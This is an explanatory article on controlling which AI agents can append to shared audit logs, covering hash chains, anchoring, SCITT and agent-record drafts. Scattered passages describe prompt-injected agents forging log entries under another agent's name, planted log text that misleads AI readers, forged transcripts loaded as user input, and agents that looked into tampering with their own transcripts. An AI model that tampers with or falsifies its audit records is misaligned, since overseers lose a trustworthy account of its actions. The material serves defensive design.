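# Restricting which AI agents can write to shared audit logs

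## Shared audit logs and permission to write to them

An audit log is a record of actions that an organisation keeps so that someone can later work out what happened, in what order and on whose authority. Operating systems, banks and hospitals have used audit logs for decades. Who may write to them is an old question, but AI agents make it more pressing because several agents often work on the same task and record their actions in the same place, and they can often influence the software that writes the record. Restricting write access means deciding which agents (or programs acting for them) may add entries, under which name, and within what limits.

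An agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as files, a command line, email or web services. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe how a language model becomes an agent by running in a loop in which it plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The model only produces text. Software called the harness turns that text into actions, passes the results back to the model and usually writes the record. The operator is the organisation that configures the agents, supplies their credentials and is responsible for them. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, place the operator between the human user and the agent in the chain of authority.

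Take a furniture wholesaler that operates three agents. An ordering agent places orders with suppliers, a payments agent pays them, and a stock agent updates the warehouse records. All three add entries to one file, the shared audit log. After a morning's work it contains:

1. 09:00, ordering agent: ordered 30 chairs from supplier A
2. 09:02, payments agent: paid £900 to supplier A
3. 11:40, stock agent: recorded delivery of 30 chairs

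An auditor reading a shared audit log needs to know whether anyone has changed an entry (integrity), whether the log includes every action it should (completeness), and which agent, operator and authorising person are responsible for each entry (attribution). Cryptography helps a great deal with integrity, somewhat with attribution, and very little with completeness.

### Hashes, HMACs and signatures

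A hash function takes data of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The common SHA-256 function returns 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. But hashing involves no secret, so anyone who changes "£900" to "£90" in a log entry can also compute the new hash. A hash stored next to its entry therefore mainly protects against accidental changes.

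A hash-based message authentication code, or HMAC, is calculated with a secret key, so only a key holder can compute or check the correct value. If the wholesaler's three agents and the log service all use one key, a correct value shows only that one of the four produced the entry. Separate keys let the log service tell the agents apart, but the service still holds a copy of every key and could forge any agent's entries.

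Digital signatures remove that problem by using a private key to make signatures and a public key to check them. The payments agent's harness can sign entry 2, and the log service and an outside auditor can both check the signature without being able to produce one. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes a system that screens AI-written plans for editing genomes. The released version uses an HMAC key kept in the same process as the screening program, and the paper claims only that the key exposes alteration by someone without access to that process. The paper says a real deployment needs a key outside the process and a verifier who cannot sign.

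A signature authenticates what the signer asserted but does not make it true. Zhou (2026) tested this in *CATP*, using a system that records permission decisions for coding agents. Zhou made receipts with valid signatures whose fields contradicted the log entries they cited. Five kinds of contradiction passed the original verifier because it never compared those fields. The verifier rejected the same receipts once Zhou added the comparisons. Another fault occurred before signing. The part of CATP that translates commands from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, joined the pieces of a command with spaces, so two different commands could become the same record before hashing, and better verification could not then tell them apart.

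### A chain of three entries

A hash chain ties each entry to its predecessor. It begins from a fixed public value h_0, such as a row of zeros, and continues:

h_1 = H(entry_1, h_0)
h_2 = H(entry_2, h_1)
h_3 = H(entry_3, h_2)

In general, h_i = H(entry_i, h_(i-1)). The log stores each hash beside its entry. The latest hash, here h_3, is the head of the chain and depends on everything before it.

Suppose someone changes the payment in entry 2 to £90. A verifier who recomputes the chain gets a value that differs from the stored h_2. If the editor also replaces h_2, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because h_3 was computed from the old h_2. The log in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a permission system for agents, uses the same kind of chain. Each row's hash covers the previous hash, a sequence number and the row's content in a standard format. The verification program reports the first break and whether it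 is a gap in the numbering, a wrong predecessor or a changed row.

Two manipulations leave the hash chain unbroken. Someone can delete entry 3, and the hashes of entries 1 and 2 will still be valid. As Mahaboob Ali and colleagues put it, "every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain", so a log with its end cut off looks like a log that was always shorter. Someone with write access to the whole file can also change entry 2 and then recompute h_2 and h_3, which requires no secret.

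Replacing the plain hash with an HMAC stops an attacker from recomputing the chain without the key. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) uses h_j = HMAC_k(j, e_j, h_(j-1)), where k is the key, j the position and e_j the entry, and proves that someone without k has no realistic chance of getting an altered chain past the verifier. The proof does not cover the removal of entries from the end of the log, and detecting that requires a separate record of the log's length. Anyone who holds k can still rebuild the entire chain, and in many organisations the log's administrator holds it.

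Anchoring addresses both gaps by having an outside party keep a record of the log's state. At noon the wholesaler sends that party h_3 and the number 3. If the log later has only two entries, it is too short, and if its three entries have been rewritten, its head no longer matches h_3. Entries added after noon are unprotected until the next anchor. Zhou tested this on a 600-entry log with an independent checkpoint taken at entry 400. The checkpoint exposed a cut to 350 entries but not a cut to 550, because all the missing entries were newer than the checkpoint. How often to anchor therefore depends on how much recent history the operator can tolerate losing. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, suggests anchoring after every privileged action where the risk is high and once per mission in a simulator.

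The choice of outside party depends on who might end up in dispute. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) think a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audit. Two firms that have already agreed on an auditor can use a timestamping service or a public append-only log. They recommend a public blockchain only for parties who never agreed on a neutral intermediary, and estimate its cost at $2.30 for 100,000 events with one anchor per 100 events.

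A Merkle tree reduces the work of checking a large log. The log software hashes each entry, hashes those hashes in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. Changing, removing or inserting an entry changes the root. To show that entry 2 of four belongs to the tree, the operator supplies the hash of entry 1 and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4, and the auditor uses these with entry 2 to recompute the root. For a log of a million entries, the operator supplies about 20 hashes. The auditor never has to see the other entries, which is useful when agents with different confidentiality rules share a log. Bindschaedler and colleagues build a tree over each batch of entries and chain the roots using R_t = H(M_t, R_(t-1)), where M_t is the root of batch t. They anchor only R_t.

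The table below shows what a verifier can detect in the wholesaler's log. The HMAC column applies only if the attacker does not have the key, and the last column applies only if the operator anchored the head and the count after entry 3.

| What happened | Plain hash chain | HMAC chain | Chain with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits entry 2 and nothing else | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone deletes entry 3 | No | No | Yes |
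| Someone edits entry 2 and recomputes the chain | No | Yes | Yes |
| An agent adds a false entry 4 by the normal route | No | No | No |
| An agent acts and adds no entry | No | No | No |

### Append, edit, read, administer

Sharing a chain creates a practical difficulty that leads straight to the question of permissions. If the payments agent and the stock agent both append at the same instant, both may link to the same predecessor, and the chain forks. Something has to put entries in order. Bindschaedler and colleagues send every entry through a single writing path, and Zhou uses a lock (20 simultaneous requests produced one valid chain with all 20 entries). In either design an agent has no need to touch the log file. It only needs to hand over an entry, and so it needs much less than what computer users ordinarily call write access. Four permissions are worth keeping apart:

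- Append is the right to add entries without changing, deleting or reading others.
- Edit or delete is the right to alter what is already there. No agent needs it for its own work, though an operator may need some controlled form of it, for instance to remove personal data.
- Read is the right to see entries. Logs collect sensitive material from every agent that writes to them, so an agent that can append should not automatically see what the others have added.
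- Administer is the right to grant the other three, hold the keys and control the storage. An administrator who also runs the verifier can rewrite a log and then certify it, as Mahaboob Ali and colleagues concede of their own release.

Operating systems have long restricted how programs can write to system logs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) lists mandatory access rules, strict permissions on log directories, and a Linux attribute that lets programs add to a file but not overwrite it. The kernel, the protected core of the system, enforces these rules whatever a program attempts. Most agents instead keep a simple JSON log file, which their own tools and add-ons can overwrite. Pirch and colleagues tried to tamper with the logs of four open-source assistants, with access only to the agents' messaging channels. They succeeded on OpenClaw,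 IronClaw and NemoClaw and failed on Nanobot. They mostly used recommended default settings, so the results describe what a typical user would have installed. They counted an attack as successful if one of up to three attempts worked, so the results don't show how often such attacks succeed.

That study did not cover coding agents. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from October, compares 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks with their counterparts in agent products. It judged 11 equivalent and 65 missing, and most of the missing ones were protections. Its finding on logging matches the earlier one. An operating system's kernel writes the audit trail, but an agent's transcript is written by the process under audit, into files that the agent's own tools can modify. The preprint also found that access checks sit in individual tools, so a file that one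 tool protects may still be accessible through another. The overall count deserves some caution, since 84 of the 116 verdicts rest on documentation and argument alone. The experiments covered three products (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) with one model.

The two comparisons suggest slightly different remedies. Pirch and colleagues would let only the agent's runtime, roughly the harness, write to the log. They would also make storage append-only or tamper-evident and control who can read it. This keeps tools and add-ons from writing to the log, but it leaves the harness as the only writer, which is already the usual arrangement and the one *Hearsay* (2026) examines. Li and colleagues would want a log that the agent cannot write to at all. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed architecture for investigating harm in multi-agent systems, similarly requires recording outside the agents' influence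 and gives monitoring programs read-only access to the evidence. This stronger remedy seems right wherever the agent can influence its harness. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases by the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes no agent that effectively erased its logs, but METR (2026) later reported agents that looked into tampering with their own transcripts.

In June 2026, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026, *NovaFabric*) read the documentation of eleven tools for tracing agents and found none that made stored traces tamper-evident. NovaFabric competes with those tools, so the comparison is not neutral, but anyone can check it against the same documentation.

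### What a permitted writer can still do

Removing permission to edit entries does not stop an agent from appending a false one. Suppose the wholesaler's ordering agent reads a malicious web page and then appends a fourth entry: "payments agent: refund of £5,000 approved by the finance director". The log software computes h_4 = H(entry_4, h_3), and every check succeeds. The next anchor then protects the false entry just as it protects the true ones, and anyone who quietly removes it will appear to have tampered with the log. Tamper evidence therefore cannot replace control over appending, which has to act before the entry goes in. Such a control needs both authentication and authorization, which Surapani and colleagues distinguish. Authentication establishes who sent a request, and authorization determines whether that sender may take the requested action. The ordering agent might pass authentication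 but should still fail authorization, because it should not be writing as the payments agent.

Writing under another agent's name is thus one of five threats that a scheme for restricting writers has to address. It is easy when a name is only text. Li and colleagues examined the reports that subordinate agents send to the main agent in the three coding products, and found that none authenticated the sender. Claude Code and Gemini CLI rewrote or escaped forged labels, but in Codex CLI a forged sender line looked the same as a real one. These were messages rather than log entries, but a log that copies their sender labels has the same weakness.

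An event that is never logged leaves no entry for a hash to cover, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that integrity checks on a party's own entries cannot establish that the log is complete. Omissions also happen without ill intent. Seyedkazemi Ardebili designed NovaFabric so that recording never delays the agent, and the software drops or summarises events when its local buffer fills. Zhou's CATP instead writes its record before it permits an action, and blocks the action if storage fails. This added a median delay of about 85 milliseconds per call. An operator who wants a complete log of payments should probably accept this delay, though CATP's guarantee covers only the actions that the harness submits for a decision.

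False content is harder to stop because the writer uses its own name and its own valid key, as when the stock agent records 30 chairs but only 20 arrived. Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that in NovaFabric, a holder of the signing key can sign a false record and no later check will detect it. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, if an attacker takes over the machine that runs the agent, the chain still protects entries made before the takeover but does not establish that later entries are true. Detecting a false entry requires a second record of the same event, such as one from the supplier or the warehouse door.

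Flooding means adding so many entries that the important ones become hard to find or storage runs out. In a system that drops events when its buffer is full, one agent's flood could cause another agent's entries to be lost. Append permission therefore needs to specify how much an agent can write, as well as which agent can write. Agents rarely come with such limits. Li and colleagues found none on files, processes, memory or the tokens of text that a model handles.

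The remaining threat is text planted in the log to manipulate whoever reads it. Operators increasingly use AI agents to analyse logs and repair faults, and *LogJack* (2026) studies how these agents can mistake such text for instructions. Keeping the log intact does not prevent this, because the planted text is what the writer submitted. The reader may even be the agent that produced the record. When Li and colleagues had the three coding products resume a saved session, all three loaded a forged transcript record as though the user had typed it.

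## Public logs with admission rules: Certificate Transparency and SCITT

A log's operator can restrict who appends to it by publishing admission rules and rejecting any submission that doesn't meet them. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, has worked this way for more than a decade.

When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate, which is a statement signed by a certificate authority (CA) that a public key belongs to a domain. Each browser relies on a list of CAs that it accepts, but any CA on the list can issue a certificate for any domain. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, issued a certificate for Google's domains, and someone used it to intercept the traffic of Gmail users in Iran. Google had not requested the certificate and had no public record where it could find it. Laurie, Langley and Kasper specified Certificate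 Transparency in 2013 so that domain owners could watch for certificates they had not requested.

Anyone can submit a certificate to a Certificate Transparency log, but the certificate must chain to a root certificate authority (CA) that the log accepts. Suppose a root CA certified an intermediate CA, which then signed a furniture wholesaler's certificate. The log checks the intermediate's signature on the wholesaler's certificate and the root's signature on the intermediate's certificate, then looks for the root on its published list. If either signature fails or the root isn't listed, the log rejects the submission.

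The rule keeps out spam. Without a list of accepted roots, anyone could fill the log with certificates signed by a key they made themselves. The rule also makes each entry attributable. The log keeps the whole chain, so a CA can't avoid blame for a bad certificate by leaving out part of the chain.

The admission rule does not stop an accepted CA from issuing a certificate to the wrong person. The log does not check whether the domain's owner requested the certificate, so a log that accepted DigiNotar's root would have accepted the false Google certificate. Google could then have found the certificate sooner. The rule also cannot make anyone submit certificates. The pressure to submit comes from browsers such as Chrome and Safari, which reject most certificates that arrive without a log's signed promise to include them.

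An agent log that copied this rule would accept entries from any agent whose key the operator had certified. It would exclude other agents, but it would still accept the ordering agent's false refund entry.

### Registering a statement in SCITT

Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) extends the design from certificates to signed statements of any kind. It was developed at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. After years as a draft, the architecture is now RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard dated June 2026 in the IETF's document list, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, wrote it mainly for software, where a statement might list a program's components or report a security scan. They treat Certificate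 Transparency as a special case in which the statements are certificates issued by CAs.

The party that signs a statement is the issuer, and the service that runs the log is the transparency service. Take the wholesaler's payment of £900 to supplier A. The issuer puts the text of the statement in an envelope and signs it. The envelope has a protected header, which the signature covers, naming the issuer and the subject of the statement (here perhaps the order for 30 chairs). It also has an unprotected header, which the signature does not cover. Registration then takes five steps:

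1. A client connects to the service and authenticates itself. The client need not be the issuer, and one client can submit statements for several issuers.
2. The service verifies the issuer's signature and checks that the protected header has the required fields.
3. The service applies its registration policy, the set of further conditions for admission.
4. The service adds the statement to the log, after emptying the unprotected header.
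5. The service returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the statement is in the log.

A valid signature in the second step would mean little if the service accepted any key, so the service keeps a list of trust anchors, the starting points for deciding whether to trust a key. A trust anchor might be a root certificate, as in Certificate Transparency, or an identity provider that vouches for its users. With certificates, the service must build and check the complete path from the issuer's certificate to one of its current roots.

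Separating the client from the issuer is useful for a company with many agents, because one program can submit for all of them while each statement keeps its own signature. But the wholesaler then has to decide both which programs may connect and whose signatures the log will accept. Birkholz and colleagues specify only the second and leave client authentication to each implementation, so two services that conform to the standard may have very different controls on who can connect.

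The issuer can be an organisation, a device, a user or some other entity, so the architecture allows either each of the wholesaler's three agents to sign for itself or the wholesaler to sign for all of them.

### Why the policy goes into the log

The service's operator decides how strict the registration policy is. It might admit only the payments agent's statements about payments, or everything with a valid signature from a trusted issuer. Birkholz and colleagues require an explicit policy even in the second case, and they require the service to register the policy and the trust anchors in its own log as signed statements. At each registration, the service must apply the policy it most recently committed to that log.

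For example, suppose the wholesaler's log begins with a policy at position 1 that admits all three agents. After the trouble with the refund entry, the wholesaler registers a new policy at position 180 that excludes the ordering agent. An auditor later finds a statement from the ordering agent at position 212. Because the policies are in the log, the auditor can see that the exclusion was already in force at position 212, rerun the checks and establish that the service broke its own rule. If the policies were in a separate settings file, the operator could produce whichever version suited it and claim that the exclusion came later.

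This only works if the auditor has everything the service had when it made the decision, so the service must make available the signed statement, the policy then in force and any other data it needed for authentication. The authentication data matters a good deal for agents because their credentials may last only minutes. An auditor checking a year later will find that the certificate has expired, and will need evidence that it was valid when the service received the statement.

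The first registered policy can't be checked against an earlier one. The service can instead start with a built-in policy, accept the first valid policy it receives without checks, or let an administrator set the policy through an authenticated management interface. Birkholz and colleagues prefer mechanisms that rely only on registration, because auditors can follow them without knowing how a particular service works. They consider a built-in policy that nobody can update unsuitable for a long-lived service, because any fault in it would be permanent.

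The operator can change the policy at any time, so it could admit everyone for ten minutes and then restore the old rule. The log would expose the change but would not prevent it. The log also contains no statement from a submission that the service refuses, so an auditor who replays it can find entries that should not be there but cannot tell whether the service turned away an honest agent. An operator who wants to catch wrongful refusals needs a separate record of refusals.

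Auditors also have no common policy language to rely on. The IETF's *SCRAPI* (2026), the draft interface for submitting statements to these services, covers how a service communicates a refusal but leaves the contents and evaluation of the policy out of scope. A buyer can therefore learn very little from the label "SCITT-compatible" about which agents can write to a log, and has to read the service's policy to find out.

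### What the receipt proves

A receipt contains the service's signature and the hashes needed to recompute the root of the log's Merkle tree. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, the receipt for the last of eight statements needs three hashes. The holder can check a receipt without contacting the service. They may also verify only the receipt and skip the issuer's signature, in which case they depend on the service having checked that signature properly.

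The receipt shows that the service registered this statement from this issuer. It doesn't show that the issuer registered all its other statements or, as Birkholz and colleagues note, that this one is true. To address missing statements, they advise people not to rely on a statement without a receipt from a service they trust.

That advice matches what browsers do with unlogged certificates, and it works where somebody has to see the statement before anything can happen. A website with an unlogged certificate loses visitors, but supplier A will accept £900 without asking for a receipt from a transparency service. An agent can pay and record nothing unless the bank, or some program in front of it, refuses to act until the log has an entry. Adopting SCITT for agents therefore keeps Certificate Transparency's admission rule but not the pressure that made people submit.

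Statements may not appear in the log in the order the actions happened, because issuers sign before they submit and statements can arrive late or out of order. Unless the registration policy rules this out, an auditor should not conclude that the action at position 40 happened before the one at position 41. An auditor who did could be wrong about whether the wholesaler paid before or after a delivery.

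Another risk is that a dishonest service shows one version of its log to the wholesaler and another to supplier A, which SCITT calls equivocation. The architecture requires a data structure in which everyone sees the same sequence and can check it against the receipts they hold. An issuer can also register the same statement with several services and attach all the receipts. If an attacker steals a service's signing key, Birkholz and colleagues allow the service to roll its log back to a point before the theft and continue with a new key. Agents whose entries came after that point would presumably have to register them again, which an operator that had deleted its copies could not do.

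### A SCITT record for agent actions

RFC 9943 does not define a format for recording what an agent did. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), an Internet-Draft from April 2026, proposes one. The draft is not a standard. Internet-Drafts are working documents that individuals can submit to the IETF, and they expire after six months unless someone updates them.

Emirdag gives the operator the role of issuer and an independent "evidence custodian" the role of transparency service. Auditors, regulators, insurers and trading partners later rely on the records. The operator must produce one record for every material action. These are actions that move money, make or change a contract, use regulated data, decide something that affects a person's rights, or change an outside system in a way that is hard to undo. The wholesaler's order and payment clearly qualify. The stock agent's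 update to an internal warehouse system is a less obvious case, although Emirdag recommends treating any action with externally observable consequences as material.

Before its first submission, the operator must register with the custodian a signing key bound to its identity as an organisation. It must keep the key in tamper-resistant hardware, replace it at least once a year and record each replacement in the log. Emirdag's April draft uses an action type called "key_rotation" for these records but omits it from the list of defined types, so a custodian that checked strictly against the list would refuse them.

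The required fields include:

- identifiers for the record, the session, the agent, the operator and the operator's key
- the agent's version, including the model and the software that runs it
- the type of action, when it finished and when the operator's software captured it
- hashes of the agent's input and output, and whether the action succeeded
- the tools the agent called, with hashes of what went in and came out
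- the country whose law applies, and how long to keep the record

Hashing the input and output lets the operator keep the text private and produce it later in a dispute. Emirdag applies the same method to personal or confidential details, replacing a field with its hash before signing. For payments, credit decisions and regulated data, a record without at least one such replacement fails the registration policy. The protection is weak for short values because the format adds no random data before hashing. Someone who can read the record of the £900 payment could hash every plausible amount until one matched, so custodians would still need to restrict who can read these records.

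The field for the person or organisation the agent acted for is optional, so a record can satisfy the format without identifying who authorised the payment, which is often the first thing an auditor wants to know.

### Computing the chain

Emirdag links each agent's records with a hash chain. If || means joining two pieces of data end to end, the formulas for record i are:

content_hash_i = SHA-256(payload_i)
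chain_hash_i = SHA-256(content_hash_i || chain_hash_(i-1) || timestamp_i || agent_id)

The first record has sequence number 0 and uses 32 zero bytes in place of an earlier chain hash. Suppose the wholesaler calls its payments agent "payments-agent", a name of 14 characters and 14 bytes. The input for each chain hash then contains:

| Part | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Content hash | 32 |
| Previous chain hash | 32 |
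| Time of the action in milliseconds | 8 |
| Length of the agent's name | 4 |
| "payments-agent" | 14 |
| Total | 90 |

In general, the length is 76 bytes plus the length of the name. Fixing the size and order of every part ensures that two programs given the same values compute the same hash, and that different values can't produce the same input. CATP's handling of Codex commands lacked the second protection.

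To check a record, a verifier hashes the payload and compares the result with the stored content hash, recomputes the chain hash, verifies the operator's signature, and confirms that the sequence number is one more than the previous record's. The agent's name and the time are also in the protected header, so someone can check the chain hash and the numbering without seeing the payload. However, anyone with access to the headers can see how often each agent acts and when, which may be commercially sensitive for a payments agent.

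Emirdag's claim that the chain hash in a receipt gives the same structural guarantee as a Merkle proof seems too strong. A Merkle proof connects an early record to the log's latest state with a few hashes, whereas a hash chain requires the verifier to work through the headers of all later records. The receipt also carries the custodian's signature on the record's position, but this is the custodian's promise, not proof that the record is still in the log. The April draft's receipts also do not yet follow the format that RFC 9943 requires, which Emirdag leaves for a later revision.

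### The operator signs and names the agent

Every record carries the operator's signature, and the agent appears only as a name that the operator chose. Emirdag defines three levels of identity binding, of which the custodian must require at least the lowest:

| Level | What the record needs | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimum | Names of agent and operator, and a valid signature from a registered key | Proof that the operator's key signed |
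| 2. Institutional | Level 1, plus a description of the agent's permissions and a token that has not expired | The operator's account of what the agent was allowed to do |
| 3. Delegation | Level 2, plus at least one credential that the custodian can look up | Evidence from whoever issued the credential that the agent had authority |

Level 2 adds less than its name suggests, because the format has fields for the token's type, permissions, intended recipient and expiry time, but none for the token itself or for a signature by the service that issued it. The custodian can check only that the description is present and the expiry date has not passed, and must trust the operator for the rest. Level 3 adds a credential whose signature outsiders might check. But a credential showing that the payments agent was allowed to pay suppliers does not show that it made a particular payment.

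The ordering agent might try to write as the payments agent by sending a false refund entry to the operator's recording software. If the software takes the agent's name from a trustworthy source, such as the connection on which the entry arrived, it will name the ordering agent correctly or refuse the entry. If it copies the name from the entry, it signs a false record in the payments agent's name, and the custodian admits it at Level 1. The custodian can't tell where the software got the name. Emirdag leaves the capture method open, so the operator's systems determine which agent may write under which name before SCITT is involved.

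It still makes sense to have the operator sign, because the operator is responsible for its agents in law and contract, and its signature prevents it from disowning a record. Supplier A can prove that the wholesaler authorised a payment without knowing which of three agents sent it. The signature is little help to the wholesaler's own investigators, who do need to know which agent it was. Emirdag allows for two further identifiers, one portable and one specific to the running copy of the agent, but they are optional at every level.

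Storing the key in tamper-resistant hardware stops a thief from copying it, but the hardware still signs whatever the recording software sends.

### Missing numbers, queues and outages

Emirdag claims that a gap in the sequence numbers would reveal suppressed records even when an attacker controls the recording software, but this depends on whether a record is suppressed before or after it is numbered. If the software numbers a payment 41, deletes it and sends 42, the custodian will refuse 42 because 41 is missing. But in one of the two arrangements that Emirdag permits, the same software assigns the numbers, so an attacker who controls it can drop the payment before numbering it and give 41 to the next action. The log then omits the payment without leaving a gap, as the proof in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* would lead one to expect.

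The timing rules have a similar weakness. The custodian rejects a record if the action supposedly happened after its capture, or if more than 300 seconds passed between capture and submission. These checks limit how far an honest clock can drift, but the operator supplies both times, so a fabricated payment with a recent timestamp passes.

Chaining also means that records must be processed in order, because the software can't compute record 42 until it has finished record 41. Emirdag gives each agent_id its own chain, so the wholesaler's ordering, payments and stock agents don't delay one another's records. But an agent_id belongs to a deployment and stays the same across restarts and model changes. If the wholesaler runs 50 copies of its payments agent at the end of the month, all 50 must add their records to the same chain, one at a time.

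How much this slows logging depends on who numbers the records. If the operator does, the agent's copies wait only for a local lock. In Emirdag's alternative, the custodian assigns the numbers, which adds a network exchange for every record. If each exchange takes 100 milliseconds, 50 copies of the agent can produce at most ten records a second in total. The alternative is also awkward to implement, because the operator signs the header that contains the sequence number and would have to obtain the number first.

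The wholesaler could instead give each copy its own agent_id and so its own chain. The copies could then run independently, but nothing fixes the order of records across chains, so an auditor comparing copy 7 with copy 31 would have to rely on timestamps and on optional fields that link related actions. An operator could also leave out a whole chain without creating a gap in any other. To detect this, the custodian would need a list of the agents that should be reporting, which the April draft does not require.

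RFC 9943 itself does not force issuers to queue. In a Merkle tree, the service orders statements as they arrive and can add them in batches, and no issuer has to know what came before its own statement. The issuer's chain adds a wait, but it prevents the service from rearranging statements without breaking the operator's signatures. That may be worth a short wait for payments by a single agent, but it seems less worthwhile for a fleet of research agents that make thousands of independent tool calls.

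An outage would be a more serious problem. Suppose the operator numbers its own records and cannot reach the custodian for ten minutes. When the connection returns, the custodian rejects the records from the first five minutes because they are too old for the 300-second rule. Later records are recent enough, but they link to the rejected ones, so they fail too. The April draft has no procedure for late records. The operator would have to re-sign everything since the outage began and either omit the old actions or give them a false capture time.

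All of these guarantees also require an independent custodian. If the wholesaler runs the log itself, Emirdag considers the tamper evidence void, and an operator and custodian who collude can invent or remove records. This requirement creates a market for outside custodians, in which Emirdag has an interest. *Evidence Envelope Specification* (Emirdag, 2026) provides the underlying record format under an open licence, but Emirdag's company, VERIDIC, keeps its own log, key management and access controls proprietary. This arrangement is common among people who write standards, but it is a reason to want other implementations before relying on the design. The April draft also includes a mapping to legal logging duties, with the caveat that it is not a claim of compliance.

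### The successor and its rivals

The April draft was due to expire on 15 October 2026, but the IETF's document list has a second version dated 12 October, so the proposal is still active and some of the faults described above may have been fixed. By late November the list also contained 39 related documents from outside the working group's own programme. Many of them are proposals for recording what AI agents do, including agent session receipts, "action capsules" and evidence of agent runs. A competing proposal, Toraman's *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, had grown to 97 pages by August. The working group had adopted none of these agent formats, so an operator choosing one today would be guessing which will survive.

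*Pre-Exec AI Auth SCITT Profile* (2026), which is designed to combine with Emirdag's format, describes a permit that a system registers before an agent acts and a paired record that closes the permit. This may help auditors notice omissions, such as a permit for a £900 payment that has no closing record. It helps only if the agent can't pay without the permit, because otherwise a dishonest writer can leave out both the permit and the record. When one agent delegates a task to another, the permits also have to show that the second agent has no more authority than the first.

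The 1F916 Protocol Project's *The Agent Record* (2026) takes the opposite approach to Emirdag and gives each agent its own log and signing key. Only someone with the agent's key or a credential from the registry, the service that maintains the logs, can write to an agent's record. A credential holder can therefore write without the agent's signature. For example, if an entry committing a hash of the agent's memory lacks that signature, it must be labeled as backed only by the credential.

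The registry must also disclose who holds each key. If the agent's platform holds it, a signature shows only that the platform permitted the entry, which attributes the entry no more precisely than Emirdag's design does. A separate key helps identify an agent only if other agents, and the programs around them, cannot use it.

The project addresses dishonest registries more fully than Emirdag does. Every five minutes the registry signs the current state of each log, and outside witnesses check that the new state extends the last one they saw before adding their own signatures. A registry would have to defeat all of their checks to rewrite history. The registry should also sign a receipt when it accepts an entry. If the entry never appears in the log, the receipt is evidence that the registry dropped it. This doesn't help a writer whose entry the registry refused.

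By the project's own account, the design has had some use, with a registry of more than 600 agents, but no independent party has yet rebuilt the verifier from the specification. Two of the reviewers who attacked the existing verifier found cases in which it checked a signature with a key taken from the file being tested. An attacker could have made a new key, signed a false history with it and supplied both. Under the revised draft, the verifier reports such a result as "unanchored", however many signatures pass. A verifier for any agent log should likewise get the keys of permitted writers from a source that the writers do not control.

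### An auditing architecture that does not trust the agent

Emirdag's format and the 1F916 design both concern records that one side makes about itself. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes collecting records from everyone involved. In its example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. If each company has only its own log, the user can't tell which of the three agents went wrong.

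In their architecture, the user's software records the request and any approvals, each agent records its actions and what it delegates, and the service that receives the final request records it as it arrived. A shared identifier travels with the task so that an auditor can join the records later. The receiving service's record is particularly valuable because the agent making the request did not write it. For example, if a booking agent claims to have asked for an economy ticket but the airline's system recorded a request for business class, an auditor can see the conflict.

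An auditing service, separate from the agents and tools, puts the records into a common format, signs them and registers them with a SCITT log. An agent that signs its own records must use a key tied to its workload (the particular running program), never a long-lived key shared with other agents. Kühlewind and Birkholz also want the format for actions to identify the recorder separately from the agent it recorded. This would show whether the signer took the action or reports having seen another party take it, which Emirdag's records leave unclear. For conversations between users and agents, they point to a separate draft format, *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), which covers messages, tool calls and reasoning traces.

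Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest a standard registration policy for audit records, but leave it for future work. The policy would specify which issuers a log may admit (agents, sub-agents or independent recorders) and which kinds of content it will accept. The log could then reject a record from an agent that was not authorised to write it. The log in Emirdag's design could not do this because it recognises only the operator.

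That policy is still unwritten, and sub-agents will make it hard to write. An agent may create a sub-agent for a thirty-second task, with a credential that expires soon afterwards, so registering every sub-agent by name in advance would be impractical. The policy could instead accept any credential that leads back to an approved issuer, such as the wholesaler's identity system, as Certificate Transparency does, but this would admit agents as a group. To stop the ordering agent from recording payments, the policy would also need to check the identity in each credential against the agent's name in the record, and specify what that agent is allowed to report.

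Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture cannot handle a service that refuses to record what happened on its side, or collusion across all the roles. They also allow a simpler arrangement where each agent keeps its own store and exchanges records with the agents it works with. This needs no outside service, but the party that runs the agent also runs its store. The draft dates from September 2026 and, like its competitors, is the work of individuals, not the IETF as a whole. Birkholz is also an author of RFC 9943, which may help the draft's chances.

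## Agent identities and tokens that permit only appending

A log must check which agent is submitting an entry and what that agent may append, so that the payments agent can record payments but the ordering agent cannot. A credential can prove the agent's identity. The agent's permission can come from a central list or from a token that the agent presents with the entry.

The IETF's work on agent identity is further along than its work on agent records. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) explains how agents can prove who they are with existing standards. Kasselman and colleagues work for companies including Amazon Web Services, Okta and OpenAI. By September 2026, the IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) had adopted the proposal as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. AIMS stands for Agent Identity Management System, the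 paper's term for everything an operator needs to identify its agents and control their permissions.

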